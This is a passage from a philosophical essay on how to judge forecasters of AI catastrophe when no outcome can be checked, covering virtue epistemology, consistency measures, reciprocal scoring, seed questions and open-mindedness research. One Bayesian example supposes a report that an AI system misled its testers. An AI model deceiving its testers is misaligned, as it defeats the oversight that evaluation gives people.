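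Sosa replied in 2015 that each further step adds less than the one before and that human abilities soon reach their limit, and we cannot fault people for failing to do what no human can do. Buhr and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the series then ends in a merely reliable judgement, which will not convince anyone who wanted more than reliability. They suggest that Sosa count checking one's beliefs for coherence among our basic competences, because doing so can itself give us confidence.

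Coherence would not help the minister much, because Ana's 0.4% can fit her estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how often it would go wrong, and Ben's 3% can fit his. The second step of the series matters more in their case than the fact that it never ends. Buhr and colleagues point out that people judge their own skill by drawing on memories of using it. Ana has such memories for bills and elections, but neither she nor Ben has any for catastrophes of this kind.

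### Telling a competence from an imitation

Sosa admits that reflection cannot always expose a bias. In Marshall's interview, he says that people absorb much of their common sense from their culture without reasoning their way to it, and absorb superstition the same way. Someone deeply enough committed to nonsense may still believe it after long reflection. In his view, a sound intuition differs from an absorbed prejudice because it comes from a reliable source. Confidence doesn't show that an intuition is sound, since Sosa thinks therapy could induce confidence without making anyone more reliable.

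This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call Ana or Ben competent. Ana may have absorbed the idea that predictions of doom are always wrong, and Ben the idea that powerful inventions escape their makers' control. Either idea could feel like insight to the person who holds it, and neither person has scores that would reveal the mistake.

A reliabilist can again reply that a difference may be real even if nobody can detect it, but the minister still has to decide whom to trust. She can at least check whether an adviser's estimates are consistent. If an adviser's estimate of the same risk changed a hundredfold when she asked for odds instead of a percentage, she would have good reason to think the adviser was not competent to estimate it. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence of competence, because an adviser with a consistent prejudice would pass it too.

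### What can a forecaster take for granted?

Sosa's theory of default assumptions offers Ana a way to defend herself. In another of Carter's examples, Curry makes a free throw in a bright arena while a beaver outside gnaws through the pole that carries the power lines. If it had bitten the other side of the pole, the lights would have gone out. Curry knows nothing about the beaver, but on Sosa's view his shot is still fully apt. Working lights are a background condition. His situation is suitable only if the lights work, but he can assume that they do without knowing it, provided that nothing suggests otherwise.

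Sosa extends the idea to knowledge. Suppose a maniac with an enormous hydrogen bomb tosses a coin to decide whether to set it off, and the result is that he doesn't. Sosa finds it implausible that this near miss would spoil everything people around the world were doing well at the time. Ana could argue that she too may assume the world will go on working roughly as it did when she earned her scores. If so, her uncertain situation would be no reason to criticise her.

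Greco doubts that requiring such assumptions explains anything new. Virtue epistemologists had always allowed that a person can know something without knowing that every background condition holds, and he thinks this older point is explanation enough. A contributor to the *Book symposium on Ernest Sosa's Epistemic Explanations* challenges Sosa's argument that knowledge can rest on mere assumptions.

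Carter objects that Sosa has no principled way to separate what a performer may ignore from what she must watch. Normal blood glucose looks like a background condition for the alertness chess requires, but serious players monitor it, and in a six-hour game they would be negligent not to. Asking what concerns a player as a player might settle the matter in chess, but it doesn't help with inquiry, where the inquirer's concern is "in principle, everything". Carter proposes instead that a performer may ignore a risk if the working rules of her practice give her no easy way to guard against it. Forecasters have a rule of asking how closely past cases resemble the present one. Ana could easily have followed it, and doing so would have alerted her to the risk, so on Carter's proposal she may not ignore it either.

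Ana's defence also fails for a simpler reason. Curry can ignore the chance that the lights will go out because his job is to score. If his job were to estimate that chance, he could not assume that they would stay on. Ana is asking whether AI will upset the conditions on which ordinary life depends, so she cannot assume that those conditions will remain stable. Even if she were entitled to assume it, that would not help the minister, because the conditions would still actually have to remain stable.

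Ana's methods might suit the question only by luck. Sosa's discussion of fake barns suggests how he would treat her in that case. In his example, a traveller sees a real barn in a region full of painted façades that would have fooled him. In the 2016 interview, Sosa held that the traveller has animal knowledge but lacks "reflective knowledge full well", because he was not competent to assume that what he saw was real. By 2021, Sosa allowed that such a person has reflective knowledge, though it is not secure. On the later view, Ana might know more than anyone could responsibly credit her with knowing.

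### Declining to shoot

Sosa thinks hunters can also do well or badly at holding their fire. He says a person considering a question should aim to answer it if and only if her answer would be apt. She can fail by answering when she would not be reliable enough, or by staying silent when she would. Someone who shot only at targets a foot away would never miss, but Sosa calls this an "unimpressive competence". He finds the same idea in Descartes, who held that a person who affirms something without perceiving it clearly is at fault even if she happens to be right. By that standard, one of our two analysts could give the correct probability and still deserve criticism for giving a probability at all.

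The minister can test this competence without waiting for a catastrophe. She could give Ana 200 short-term questions, let her decline 40, and ask for probabilities on those 40 anyway. If Ana's Brier score was 0.12 on the questions she accepted and 0.24 on the ones she declined, Ana would have shown that she knows roughly where her skill ends. Almost any forecaster who can do that should hesitate over a question about extinction by 2100. The test is imperfect, because Ana might recognise the limits of her skill on familiar questions but not on others. But caution carries over to unfamiliar questions more easily than accuracy does.

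A reasoner who declines to give a precise estimate can still give a range. Any probability allows for doubt about whether the event will happen, but an estimate of 0.4% is also a fairly confident claim about the size of the risk, since it excludes Ben's 3%. Ana might be competent to say that the chance is below 10% but not that it is 0.4%. As she widens the range, she becomes more likely to be right but her answer becomes less useful. A range of 0% to 100% is certain to be right but takes no skill to give, like hitting a target from a foot away.

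The minister may still want a single figure because she has a budget to set. Under Sosa's distinction between judging and guessing, Ana can honestly give her one as long as she says that it is a guess. Similarly, a hunter with a starving family may have good reason to take a shot that no hunting instructor would recommend. But the minister should avoid a procedure that considers only people who volunteer a precise number. If competent forecasters tend to decline, she will get estimates mainly from people who did not notice that the question was beyond their ability to answer reliably.

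## What can be measured about judgement when no outcome arrives?

The minister needs known answers to test whether Ana declines the right questions, but not to test whether Ana's estimate changes when someone asks for odds instead of a percentage. In 1996 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond called the qualities these tests measure correspondence and coherence. A judgement has correspondence if it matches the world, as a forecast of rain does when it rains. Brier scores measure this. A judgement has coherence if it is internally consistent, for instance if a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability.

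Coherence does not guarantee correspondence with the facts. Someone who adds in her head and always gives too much weight to the left-hand number follows a consistent rule but gets wrong answers. Researchers can check how often coherence and correspondence go together by taking a measure that doesn't require known answers, applying it to a task where they know the answers, and seeing whether the most accurate people score best.

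### Rating the same case twice

In 2003, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to measure judgement in work where nobody can look up the right answer, such as grading essays or sentencing offenders. They reasoned that a good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it is repeated. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency. Discrimination is usually the mean square between cases, which measures how much a person's ratings vary from case to case. Inconsistency is the mean square within cases, which measures how much the person's repeated ratings of the same case vary.

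Suppose Ana rates the danger of three imagined AI incidents from 0 to 100, and rates them again a month later. She gives the first incident 18 and 22, the second 48 and 52, and the third 78 and 82. Her averages are 20, 50 and 80, so the mean square between incidents is 2 × (30² + 0² + 30²)/2 = 1,800. Each of her six ratings is 2 points from the average for its incident, so the mean square within incidents is 6 × 2²/3 = 8. Her CWS is 1,800/8 = 225.

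Ben gives 30 and 50, 40 and 60, and 50 and 70. The same arithmetic gives 200 for both quantities, so his CWS is 1. His ratings vary no more between incidents than we would expect from the noise in his ratings of a single incident.

A third analyst rates incidents by the length of their descriptions, and the most dangerous incident happens to have the shortest. His ratings are 78 and 82, 48 and 52, and 18 and 22. His CWS is also 225, although his ranking is the reverse of Ana's. Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high CWS does not show that someone did a task correctly, though they hold that anyone who does a task well will have a high CWS.

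Psychologists tested the index on two tasks with known answers. In one, 20 college students had a few seconds to look at pairs of numbers before adding or multiplying them in their heads, and they saw every pair twice. Their ranking by CWS had a correlation of 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy, so the student with the higher CWS would be the more accurate of two roughly two times in three. In the other, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points. The researchers calculated CWS only from how far the ball travelled, without using the position of the target. The correlation with accuracy was 0.68, so the golfer with the higher CWS would be the better of two about three times in four.

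The CWS index did less well with pilots. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. The qualified pilots discriminated best between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

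One explanation is that people can be consistent by remembering what they said last time. Pauley and colleagues repeated the study with qualified pilots only, and added a task meant to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. This time CWS was related to flight experience. This is encouraging, but flight experience is only a stand-in for good judgement of risk, and the researchers changed both the procedure and the participants.

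The minister could not use CWS on the catastrophe estimate itself, because it is a single case and Ana would remember having said 0.4%. She could use it on a set of invented scenarios that vary in danger, if Ana rated them all twice, weeks apart and in a different order. She would then learn whether Ana's view of danger is stable and sensitive to detail, but not whether it is sensitive to the right details.

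### Probabilities that contradict one another

Ana's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. The probability she gives to a catastrophe by 2050 should not be higher than the one she gives to a catastrophe by 2100, and the probability she gives to human extinction should not be higher than the one she gives to a catastrophe of any kind.

Other contradictions are harder to notice. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.4%. She also sees a 60% chance that AI able to replace human workers cheaply will arrive by 2070, and a 1% chance of such a catastrophe if it does. The last two estimates imply that the chance of catastrophe is at least 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%, which is more than 0.4%.

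A bookmaker could exploit this with two tickets. The first pays $1,000 if there is a catastrophe, and the second pays $1,000 only if such AI has also arrived by 2070. By her own figures, Ana should be willing to sell the first for $4 and buy the second for $6. The bookmaker takes both deals and is $2 ahead. If he has to pay her on the second ticket, she has to pay him the same amount on the first, so he cannot lose. His guaranteed profit is one way to measure how inconsistent she is.

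The check does not show which number is wrong. Ana could raise her 0.4% to 0.6%, or she could lower the chance of such AI to 40%, and she would pass either way. (At 40% she would also have to say that there is no risk at all if such AI arrives later or not at all.)

The same check can be applied to real forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.225%, or 1% if such AI exists by 2070. To be consistent, anyone who gives both answers must put the chance of such AI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%. For the AI experts, whose medians were 2% and 6%, the limit is one in three. The medians combine answers from different people, so perhaps nobody in the survey contradicted themselves. But a forecaster who gave either pair of answers and now thinks such AI is likely by 2070 needs to revise at least one of these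 estimates.

Consistency checks are especially useful for language models, which are hard to test fairly on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the answers leak. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. A model can infer that the answer is no if it has information that the question is being scored in 2025, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines also return pages with the wrong dates, and a model may find human forecasts of the same event and copy them. A consistency check has no outcome to leak. Testers can also repeat a question in fresh sessions, where the model has no memory of its earlier answers, which avoids the problem with the pilots. However, a model that copies consistent human forecasts will still look consistent.

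### Predicting what other forecasters will predict

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for matching other people. An organiser divides forecasters into two separate groups and scores each person by how close her forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser can score forecasts the day they come in, even for a question about the next century. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this kind of reward for its long-range questions.

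The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. If Ana thinks the other group is skilled and hard-working, her best guess at its median is her own best guess at the answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, show how this could fail. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always models carefully, and careful modellers can expect to reach the same number, those two can win only by modelling carefully as well.

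Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Everyone forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In one, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners by lottery.

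On the main measure, the median score was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Scores are in standard deviations of the control group's scores, and lower is better. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable, and both groups were clearly more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring, at −0.51 against −0.61.

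The study is good evidence that people try as hard to match a panel of good forecasters as they do to match the facts. It compared incentives and did not rank individuals, so it does not show that a person's reciprocal score measures her accuracy. The panel's 17 members were also good at this type of question. Their median score was −0.87, much better than the other groups' scores, so people who moved towards the panel generally moved towards the truth.

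Nobody knows whether any panel is good at forecasting AI catastrophe, yet the minister's choice of panel would decide whether Ana or Ben looked better. If she scored them against superforecasters like those in the tournament, Ben would do best by reporting something close to Ana's 0.4% instead of his own 3%. If she used the tournament's AI experts, Ana would do best by reporting something close to Ben's figure. Karger and colleagues foresaw that forecasters might shade their answers towards a biased panel. They suggest choosing people with strong records, but nobody has a track record on this question.

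They also considered a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't, such as the contents of an untranslated article. She would be wise to ignore it, because the other group's median won't reflect it. They propose using large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large groups help less with what someone has learned from years of working with AI systems and cannot easily write down.

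### Experts as the answer key

Researchers sometimes treat experts' opinions as the correct answers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a field where it is hard to establish which proposals are best. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the experts preferred 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that human experts would do so 77% of the time.

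Reaching the 77% took several steps. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers per proposal. At this stage, two researchers agreed in their preferences 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterwards, their agreement with people outside the pair was 49%, so discussion alone had not improved it. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence. The final test uses only strongly confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

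This is a sensible way to test whether models share the experts' clearest preferences. But the filtering removed the cases on which the experts were unsure or divided, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is one of those cases. A high rate of agreement on the remaining cases is little evidence of how far to trust the same experts on the ones removed.

An online reader of *TASTE* also objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The ten-minute figure is consistent with the published timings of 90 minutes of solo reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals.

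With 92 pairs, tossing a coin would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was only just distinguishable from chance. All the other frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, the lowest at about 41%. A score below chance could be bad luck, or it could mean that the model's preferences really differ from the experts'. This kind of test counts every such difference as a mistake by the model, even where the model is right.

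A test with outcomes gives a different picture of AI models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they choose experiments, by the amount of computing they needed to reach a given result on eight research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task. Choosing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, and models may be worse at the second. But the experts may also be poor judges of proposals, and no amount of agreement between them could rule that out.

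Baig and colleagues tested the models' consistency by showing them each pair of proposals in both orders. Some models' stated preferences changed by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose preferences changed most tended to agree with the experts least. This fits the results for CWS, though the benchmark here is the experts' opinion, not the truth.

### Seed questions

Roger Cooke's classical model is a method for combining several experts' estimates of something that nobody can check in time for a decision. Along with the question of interest, each expert answers seed questions from her own field, to which the organiser knows or will soon learn the answers. The organiser then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

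For each quantity, an expert states a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. If she is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into the four ranges these values create 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose Ben answers ten seed questions, and the four ranges contain two, three, three and two of the true answers. Four answers fell outside his low and high values, when only about one should have, so he looks overconfident.

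Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It is calculated from 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* is the share of answers in each range, *p* is the expected share and *N* is the number of questions. For Ben this is 6.2, which gives a score of about 0.10. If he got the same proportions on 20 questions, the figure would double and his score would drop to 0.006, because the same mismatch is less likely to arise by luck over more questions. The organiser weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a threshold. In one study, two of the eight experts received all the weight.

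Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reviews tests of whether it works to weight experts by their performance on seed questions. Because the questions of interest usually remain unanswered, researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and check the results against the rest. In the largest such test, Eggstaff and colleagues analysed 62 studies. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 45 of them, and the combined score for calibration and informativeness was typically about 2.5 times as high.

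Earlier tests were less favourable. Clemen removed one seed at a time, set the weights with the others and predicted the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and a similar test on 40 studies also found no significant difference. Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have earned equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one of the tails, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the combined forecast becomes 68% heads. We then test that forecast on the tail we removed. Whichever result we remove, the weights shift towards the expert who was wrong about it.

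His criticism is correct, and the larger exercise avoids the problem. But he is defending his own method, and the exercise ranks methods by the score that his weights are designed to maximise. Somewhat reassuringly, Eggstaff and colleagues reportedly found a similar advantage in how close the middle estimates were to the true values. The weights can also be unstable. In one study with 23 seeds, removing a single seed could move an expert's weight between 0.41 and 1. With only five seeds, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth just 60% of the time has a 24% chance of getting a better calibration score than a perfectly calibrated colleague.

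This evidence supports the claim that people who do well on some questions in a study tend to do well on others in the same study. For AI catastrophe, the minister could use seed questions about AI progress, such as the four outcomes in the tournament that experts predicted better than superforecasters. Those would favour the experts, but four questions are too few to be strong evidence, and they concern AI's capabilities rather than its effects on people. She could write better questions about how often deployed AI systems cause accidents or how quickly companies fix known faults. Someone would still have to judge whether those questions are similar enough to the question of catastrophe.

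### Consistent, agreed and wrong

Jones, who identifies trees by numerology, would do well on most of these measures. He counts the notches on each leaf carefully, so he always gives the same answer for the same leaf, and his CWS is high. If he trained twenty followers, they could predict one another's answers almost perfectly and would agree on nearly every tree. He could also assign probabilities that are consistent with one another. Only seed questions would reveal his mistakes, because somebody can look up what kind of tree each leaf came from.

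Agreement between experts reflects the truth when their mistakes are independent, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose 30 experts each give an estimate that is typically off by about 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by 10/√30, or 1.8 points. But if 90% of the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as the same training or the same influential book, the average will typically be off by about 9.5 points. The experts will also agree more closely, since each will typically differ from the group's average by only about 3 points instead of 10. A minister who judged the two panels by how well their members agreed would therefore trust the less accurate one.

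Ana's and Ben's colleagues may well share errors of this kind. The superforecasters in the tournament learned to forecast on similar questions, and many of the experts belonged to the same circles. The minister therefore can't learn much from agreement within either group, but the disagreement between the groups at least shows that the members of one group share a mistake.

### Evidence of reliability and signs of care

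For a reliabilist, a measure is worth using if people who score well on it tend to reach the truth. Seed questions meet this standard best, because they record actual successes, provided that they are close to the question of interest. CWS and consistency checks are indirect evidence, and are more useful for ruling advisers out than for choosing between them. Suppose that 90% of competent estimators and 60% of incompetent ones would pass a consistency check, and the minister starts out 50% confident that Ben is competent. If he passes, she should be 60% confident, and if he fails, only 20%. Agreement with experts counts only as far as we already have reason to think the experts reliable, and a good reciprocal score only as far as we trust the panel.

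A responsibilist can use some of the same measures as signs of how a person works. When Ana learns that her probabilities contradict one another, she might go back to the arguments and ask which figure was a guess, or she might change whichever number is least embarrassing. Either repair can make her probabilities consistent, but only the first is conscientious. Other good signs are that an adviser revises a score after a colleague points out something she had missed, and that she reports low confidence when her confidence is low. Time and sources also matter a little. In the study by Karger and colleagues, people with either kind of incentive for accuracy spent longer on their forecasts than the control group.

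Consistency is an imperfect sign of care. One person might rate the same incident differently because he thought it through afresh each time, while another might repeat an old answer out of habit. Prizes also make care harder to judge. A person who works hard to win $100 has been diligent, but a responsibilist such as Baehr would ask whether she would have cared about the answer without the money.

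The measures also become less useful once advisers expect them. Ana could use a spreadsheet to make all her probabilities add up, and passing the minister's consistency check would then no longer be evidence of good judgement. The minister would learn more by asking for Ana's earlier drafts and the reason for each change.

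## Does conscientious inquiry lead to truth?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner had heard doubts about its seaworthiness and considered paying for an overhaul. But he reminded himself that the ship had survived many voyages and storms, put his trust in Providence, and talked himself into a sincere belief that it was safe. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the emigrants' deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though nobody would have found out.

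The owner's best argument was that nothing had gone wrong so far. Safe voyages are some evidence that a ship is sound, but hulls weaken with age, so the early voyages were weak evidence about the next one. His fault was to use the record to dismiss a doubt that an inspection could have settled. Ana would make the same mistake if she reasoned that people have always survived their inventions and looked no further.

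Responsibilists and reliabilists can both condemn a shipowner who sends out an unsafe ship because of wishful thinking, which is on Goldman's list of processes that tend to produce error. They disagree about an owner who examines every plank and listens to the pessimists, but sends out a doomed ship because the best inspection methods he can find are unreliable. Montmarquet would still call his diligence a virtue, but a reliabilist would not if that kind of diligence usually leads to error. How much this disagreement matters depends partly on how often careful inquiry succeeds, and psychologists have some evidence about that.

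### What care requires when the subject is catastrophe

If Ben wants to do better than the shipowner, he has to look for evidence against his own view. He might start out 2% confident that AI is heading for catastrophe, then read that an AI system has misled its testers. He thinks such a report had a 90% chance of appearing if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance if it isn't. That makes the report 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so he should move to about 3%. But his confidence should also depend on how he searched. If he reads only newsletters that collect alarming stories, he would have come across one either way, so the ratio is 1 and he should stay at 2%.

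He also has to know his limits. Clifford imagined a busy man who says he has no time for the long study that would make him a competent judge of certain questions, and replied, "Then he should have no time to believe." On that rule, Ana is entitled to a guess at most after her hour.

Ben's two years of study do not settle the matter either. Clifford allowed us to go beyond our experience only by assuming that what we do not know is like what we know, and he wanted a reason for that assumption. His example is the spectroscope, which identifies substances by the light they give off when hot. Nobody can fetch a sample of the sun to check that it contains hydrogen, but the instrument measures the rate at which light vibrates whether the light comes from the sun or from a laboratory flame, so an error in one case would be an error in the other. Neither Ana nor Ben can give as good a reason for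 trusting methods that worked on familiar questions when the risk is unprecedented.

Clifford did not think these demands would stop anyone from acting. He held that we often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because we get better evidence by acting and watching what happens. The minister could pay for tests of AI systems without first believing either analyst.

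People should also inquire for longer when more depends on the answer. The psychologist Jonathan Baron's standard for good thinking, called actively open-minded thinking, covers how long to think, where to search, how much weight to give what turns up, and how confident to be in the conclusion. In a poster about how people judge sources of information, Baron and High (2019) derive from this standard the rule that people should stop thinking when the disadvantages of continuing outweigh the benefits.

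For example, another month of study by Ana might cost $10,000 and have a 2% chance of changing her estimate enough for the minister to spend the budget 10% better. If the budget is $100 million, that improvement would be worth $10 million, so the month is worth 2% of that, or $200,000, and Ana should continue. If the budget is $1 million, the month is worth only $2,000 and she should stop. With the larger budget, she should stop after an hour only if the chance that another month's work would change the decision is below 0.1%.

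### Ptolemy, Galileo and the demon who rewards vice

Montmarquet argued that a trait can be a virtue without leading to truth. Ptolemy, Newton and Einstein seem to have been roughly equal in intellectual virtue, but they differed greatly in how many of their beliefs were true, since nearly all the main claims of Ptolemy's astronomy were false. If truth were the measure of virtue, we would have to rank Ptolemy far below Einstein. The philosopher Heather Battaly goes further and would call Aristotle open-minded even if open-mindedness had given him mostly false beliefs.

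A reliabilist can reply to this argument that Ptolemy and Einstein had equally good traits but different opportunities. Ptolemy had no telescope, and with Einstein's evidence his habits might have brought him much closer to the truth. Our list of great thinkers is also a biased sample, because we remember people whose inquiries succeeded by the standards of their time and forget careful astronomers who made no progress.

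Montmarquet's other argument avoids this reply by making the traits themselves unhelpful. Instead of faking a person's experiences, as in the original problem, the demon arranges the world so that intellectual vices are the best way to reach the truth. Madison gives the case of Galileo and his incurious brother Schmalileo. The demon ensures that Galileo's open-mindedness, insight and courage produce false beliefs, while Schmalileo's dogmatism, gullibility and laziness always produce true ones. Montmarquet thought it would be absurd to conclude that Schmalileo is the virtuous brother.

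Zagzebski replied that we count traits like Galileo's as virtues only because we believe they lead to truth. If we found out that a trait did not, she argued, we would stop calling it a virtue rather than conclude that some virtues lead to error.

Madison accepts Zagzebski's premises for the sake of argument but denies that they support her conclusion. The premises are about what we believe or would come to believe, whereas the conclusion is about what virtues must actually be like. If we had misleading evidence that open-mindedness leads to error, we might stop calling it a virtue when it still was one. He also imagines a woman who has been open-minded, brave and insightful all her life. On her deathbed we learn that these traits gave her false beliefs throughout. We might stop recommending them, but he does not think we would say that she had led a life of intellectual vice.

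In practice, Zagzebski's point is stronger than this suggests. Doctors once considered bloodletting a cure for fevers. When they learned that it did not work, they concluded that it had never been a cure, not that some cures fail to heal. We seem to use "virtue" the same way when we recommend a trait as a way of reaching the truth, but not when we give a person credit for having it, because we admire people, unlike treatments, for trying. If the minister learned that Ben's kind of carefulness usually led to error, she would stop relying on him but would have no reason to think less of him.

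Madison does not side with the responsibilists, however. He compares two people who both hold their beliefs critically and give due weight to counter-evidence. One is trying to believe what is true, and the other has no relevant motive either way. He thinks both are open-minded and that open-mindedness is a virtue in both, so the motive that Montmarquet and others require seems unnecessary. He ends by suggesting that some traits may be virtues necessarily, given the kind of beings we are.

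### Does an open mind help?

Open-mindedness is on almost every philosopher's list of intellectual virtues, but it is only loosely connected with truth. Carter and Gordon point out in *Openmindedness and Truth* that whether it helps a person reach the truth depends on what she already believes and on her surroundings. Someone whose beliefs about physics are mostly true does better to hold them dogmatically, since she then cannot lose them. Where everyone tells the truth, a credulous person learns as much as an open-minded one.

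Reconsidering a person's beliefs makes them more accurate only if the reconsidering is more accurate than the beliefs were to begin with. Suppose Ben reconsiders 100 beliefs about AI and reaches the right answer 80% of the time. He will end with about 80 true beliefs, which is an improvement if 40 were true at the start but a loss if 90 were. For beliefs about catastrophe, nobody knows how accurate the original beliefs are or how often reconsidering them leads to the right answer.

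Jack Kwong replies that these examples confuse open-mindedness with mere openness. Openness alone can be a fault. The philosophers Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe a student on an introductory course who becomes a Platonist, a sceptic, a Kantian and a utilitarian, dropping each theory for the next. On Kwong's account, an open-minded person knows her own biases, takes opposing views seriously, and can tell when to reopen a question. She has no duty to reconsider a true belief that is well justified and free from bad habits of thought, so she would leave most of the 90 true beliefs alone.

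Madison accepts Kwong's account of what open-mindedness is but thinks Kwong has shown only that it leads to reasonable beliefs, rather than true ones. In Madison's example, Alys is learning Welsh, and her mischievous teacher tells her that hardly anyone outside Wales speaks it as a first language. She has every reason to trust the teacher, so even on Kwong's account she need not reopen the question. But there are native speakers in Argentine Patagonia. If everyone around her were equally misleading about everything else, her open-mindedness would give her many reasonable but false beliefs.

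Baehr connects open-mindedness with truth indirectly. He holds that taking an opposing view seriously is virtuous only if it is reasonable to believe that doing so may help one reach the truth. Carter and Gordon explain that whether this belief is reasonable depends on how strong a person's grounds are for her own view, for her own reliability on the subject, and for the reliability of whoever disagrees with her. They object that she would have to be open-minded about each of these judgements too, which leads to a regress. Perhaps she can rely on such judgements until something gives her a reason to doubt them.

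For Ana and Ben, reliability on the subject matters more. Baehr's test requires each analyst to consider how good their grounds are for thinking they are reliable about catastrophe. Both have poor grounds, so each has a reason to take the other's argument seriously. Anyone can reach that conclusion today, without waiting for an outcome. But it is only advice about whom to listen to, and following it may not bring either of them closer to the right number.

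Inquirers can also be careful about the wrong things. Carter and Gordon imagine Victor, who wants to believe as many truths as possible and spends his life finding out everything that happened in one Russian district between 1934 and 1954. He investigates each question with an open mind and gains a vast number of true beliefs, but he refuses to consider whether another subject might be worth his time. Carter and Gordon conclude that a love of truth is not enough to make his open-mindedness faultless. A forecaster who chose only questions that would improve her average score would have a similar fault.

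### When open-minded people do better

Psychologists have tested whether open-minded people are more accurate. They usually measure actively open-minded thinking with a short questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." Haran, Ritov and Mellers used this questionnaire in three online experiments, reported in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (2013).

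In the first, 183 people saw dozens of scattered objects on a screen for four seconds. They had to say which type of object was most common and give a range for the total number. They could look again as often as they liked, and they looked about six times on average. People who scored higher on the questionnaire looked more often (a correlation of 0.25), chose the right type more often (0.18) and gave ranges that contained the true number more often (0.28).

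The second experiment fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight for each of 220 people. Open-mindedness then had no significant relation to accuracy. The open-minded people in the first experiment had apparently done better because they gathered more information, not because they used it better.

In the third, 200 people predicted the winners of ten past American football games and could ask for up to ten facts about each game. The team with the better record won six of the games, and on those, people who asked for more facts were more accurate (0.31), as were open-minded people. The other four games were upsets, and on those, people who asked for more facts were much less accurate (−0.50). Open-minded people also did slightly worse on the upsets, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

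This does not show that gathering facts is a bad idea, since anyone who follows the evidence will do badly on games chosen because the evidence pointed the wrong way. Someone who always backed the team with the better record would have got six out of ten right, slightly more than the participants' average of 5.65. But careful people gain this advantage over many games, and AI catastrophe is a single case. If the evidence about it is misleading, the more diligent analyst may well be further from the truth.

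### Open-mindedness compared with other predictors

The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began in 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) studied 743 forecasters who took part for two years and made at least 30 predictions each. The 199 questions were open for 109 days on average. One was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. The forecasters took about two hours of tests before they began, and the researchers adjusted the forecasters' Brier scores for question difficulty.

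The table shows how several measures correlate with accuracy. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two random forecasters, the one who scores higher on that measure is also more accurate. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Chance that the higher scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% |
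| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 57% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 66% |

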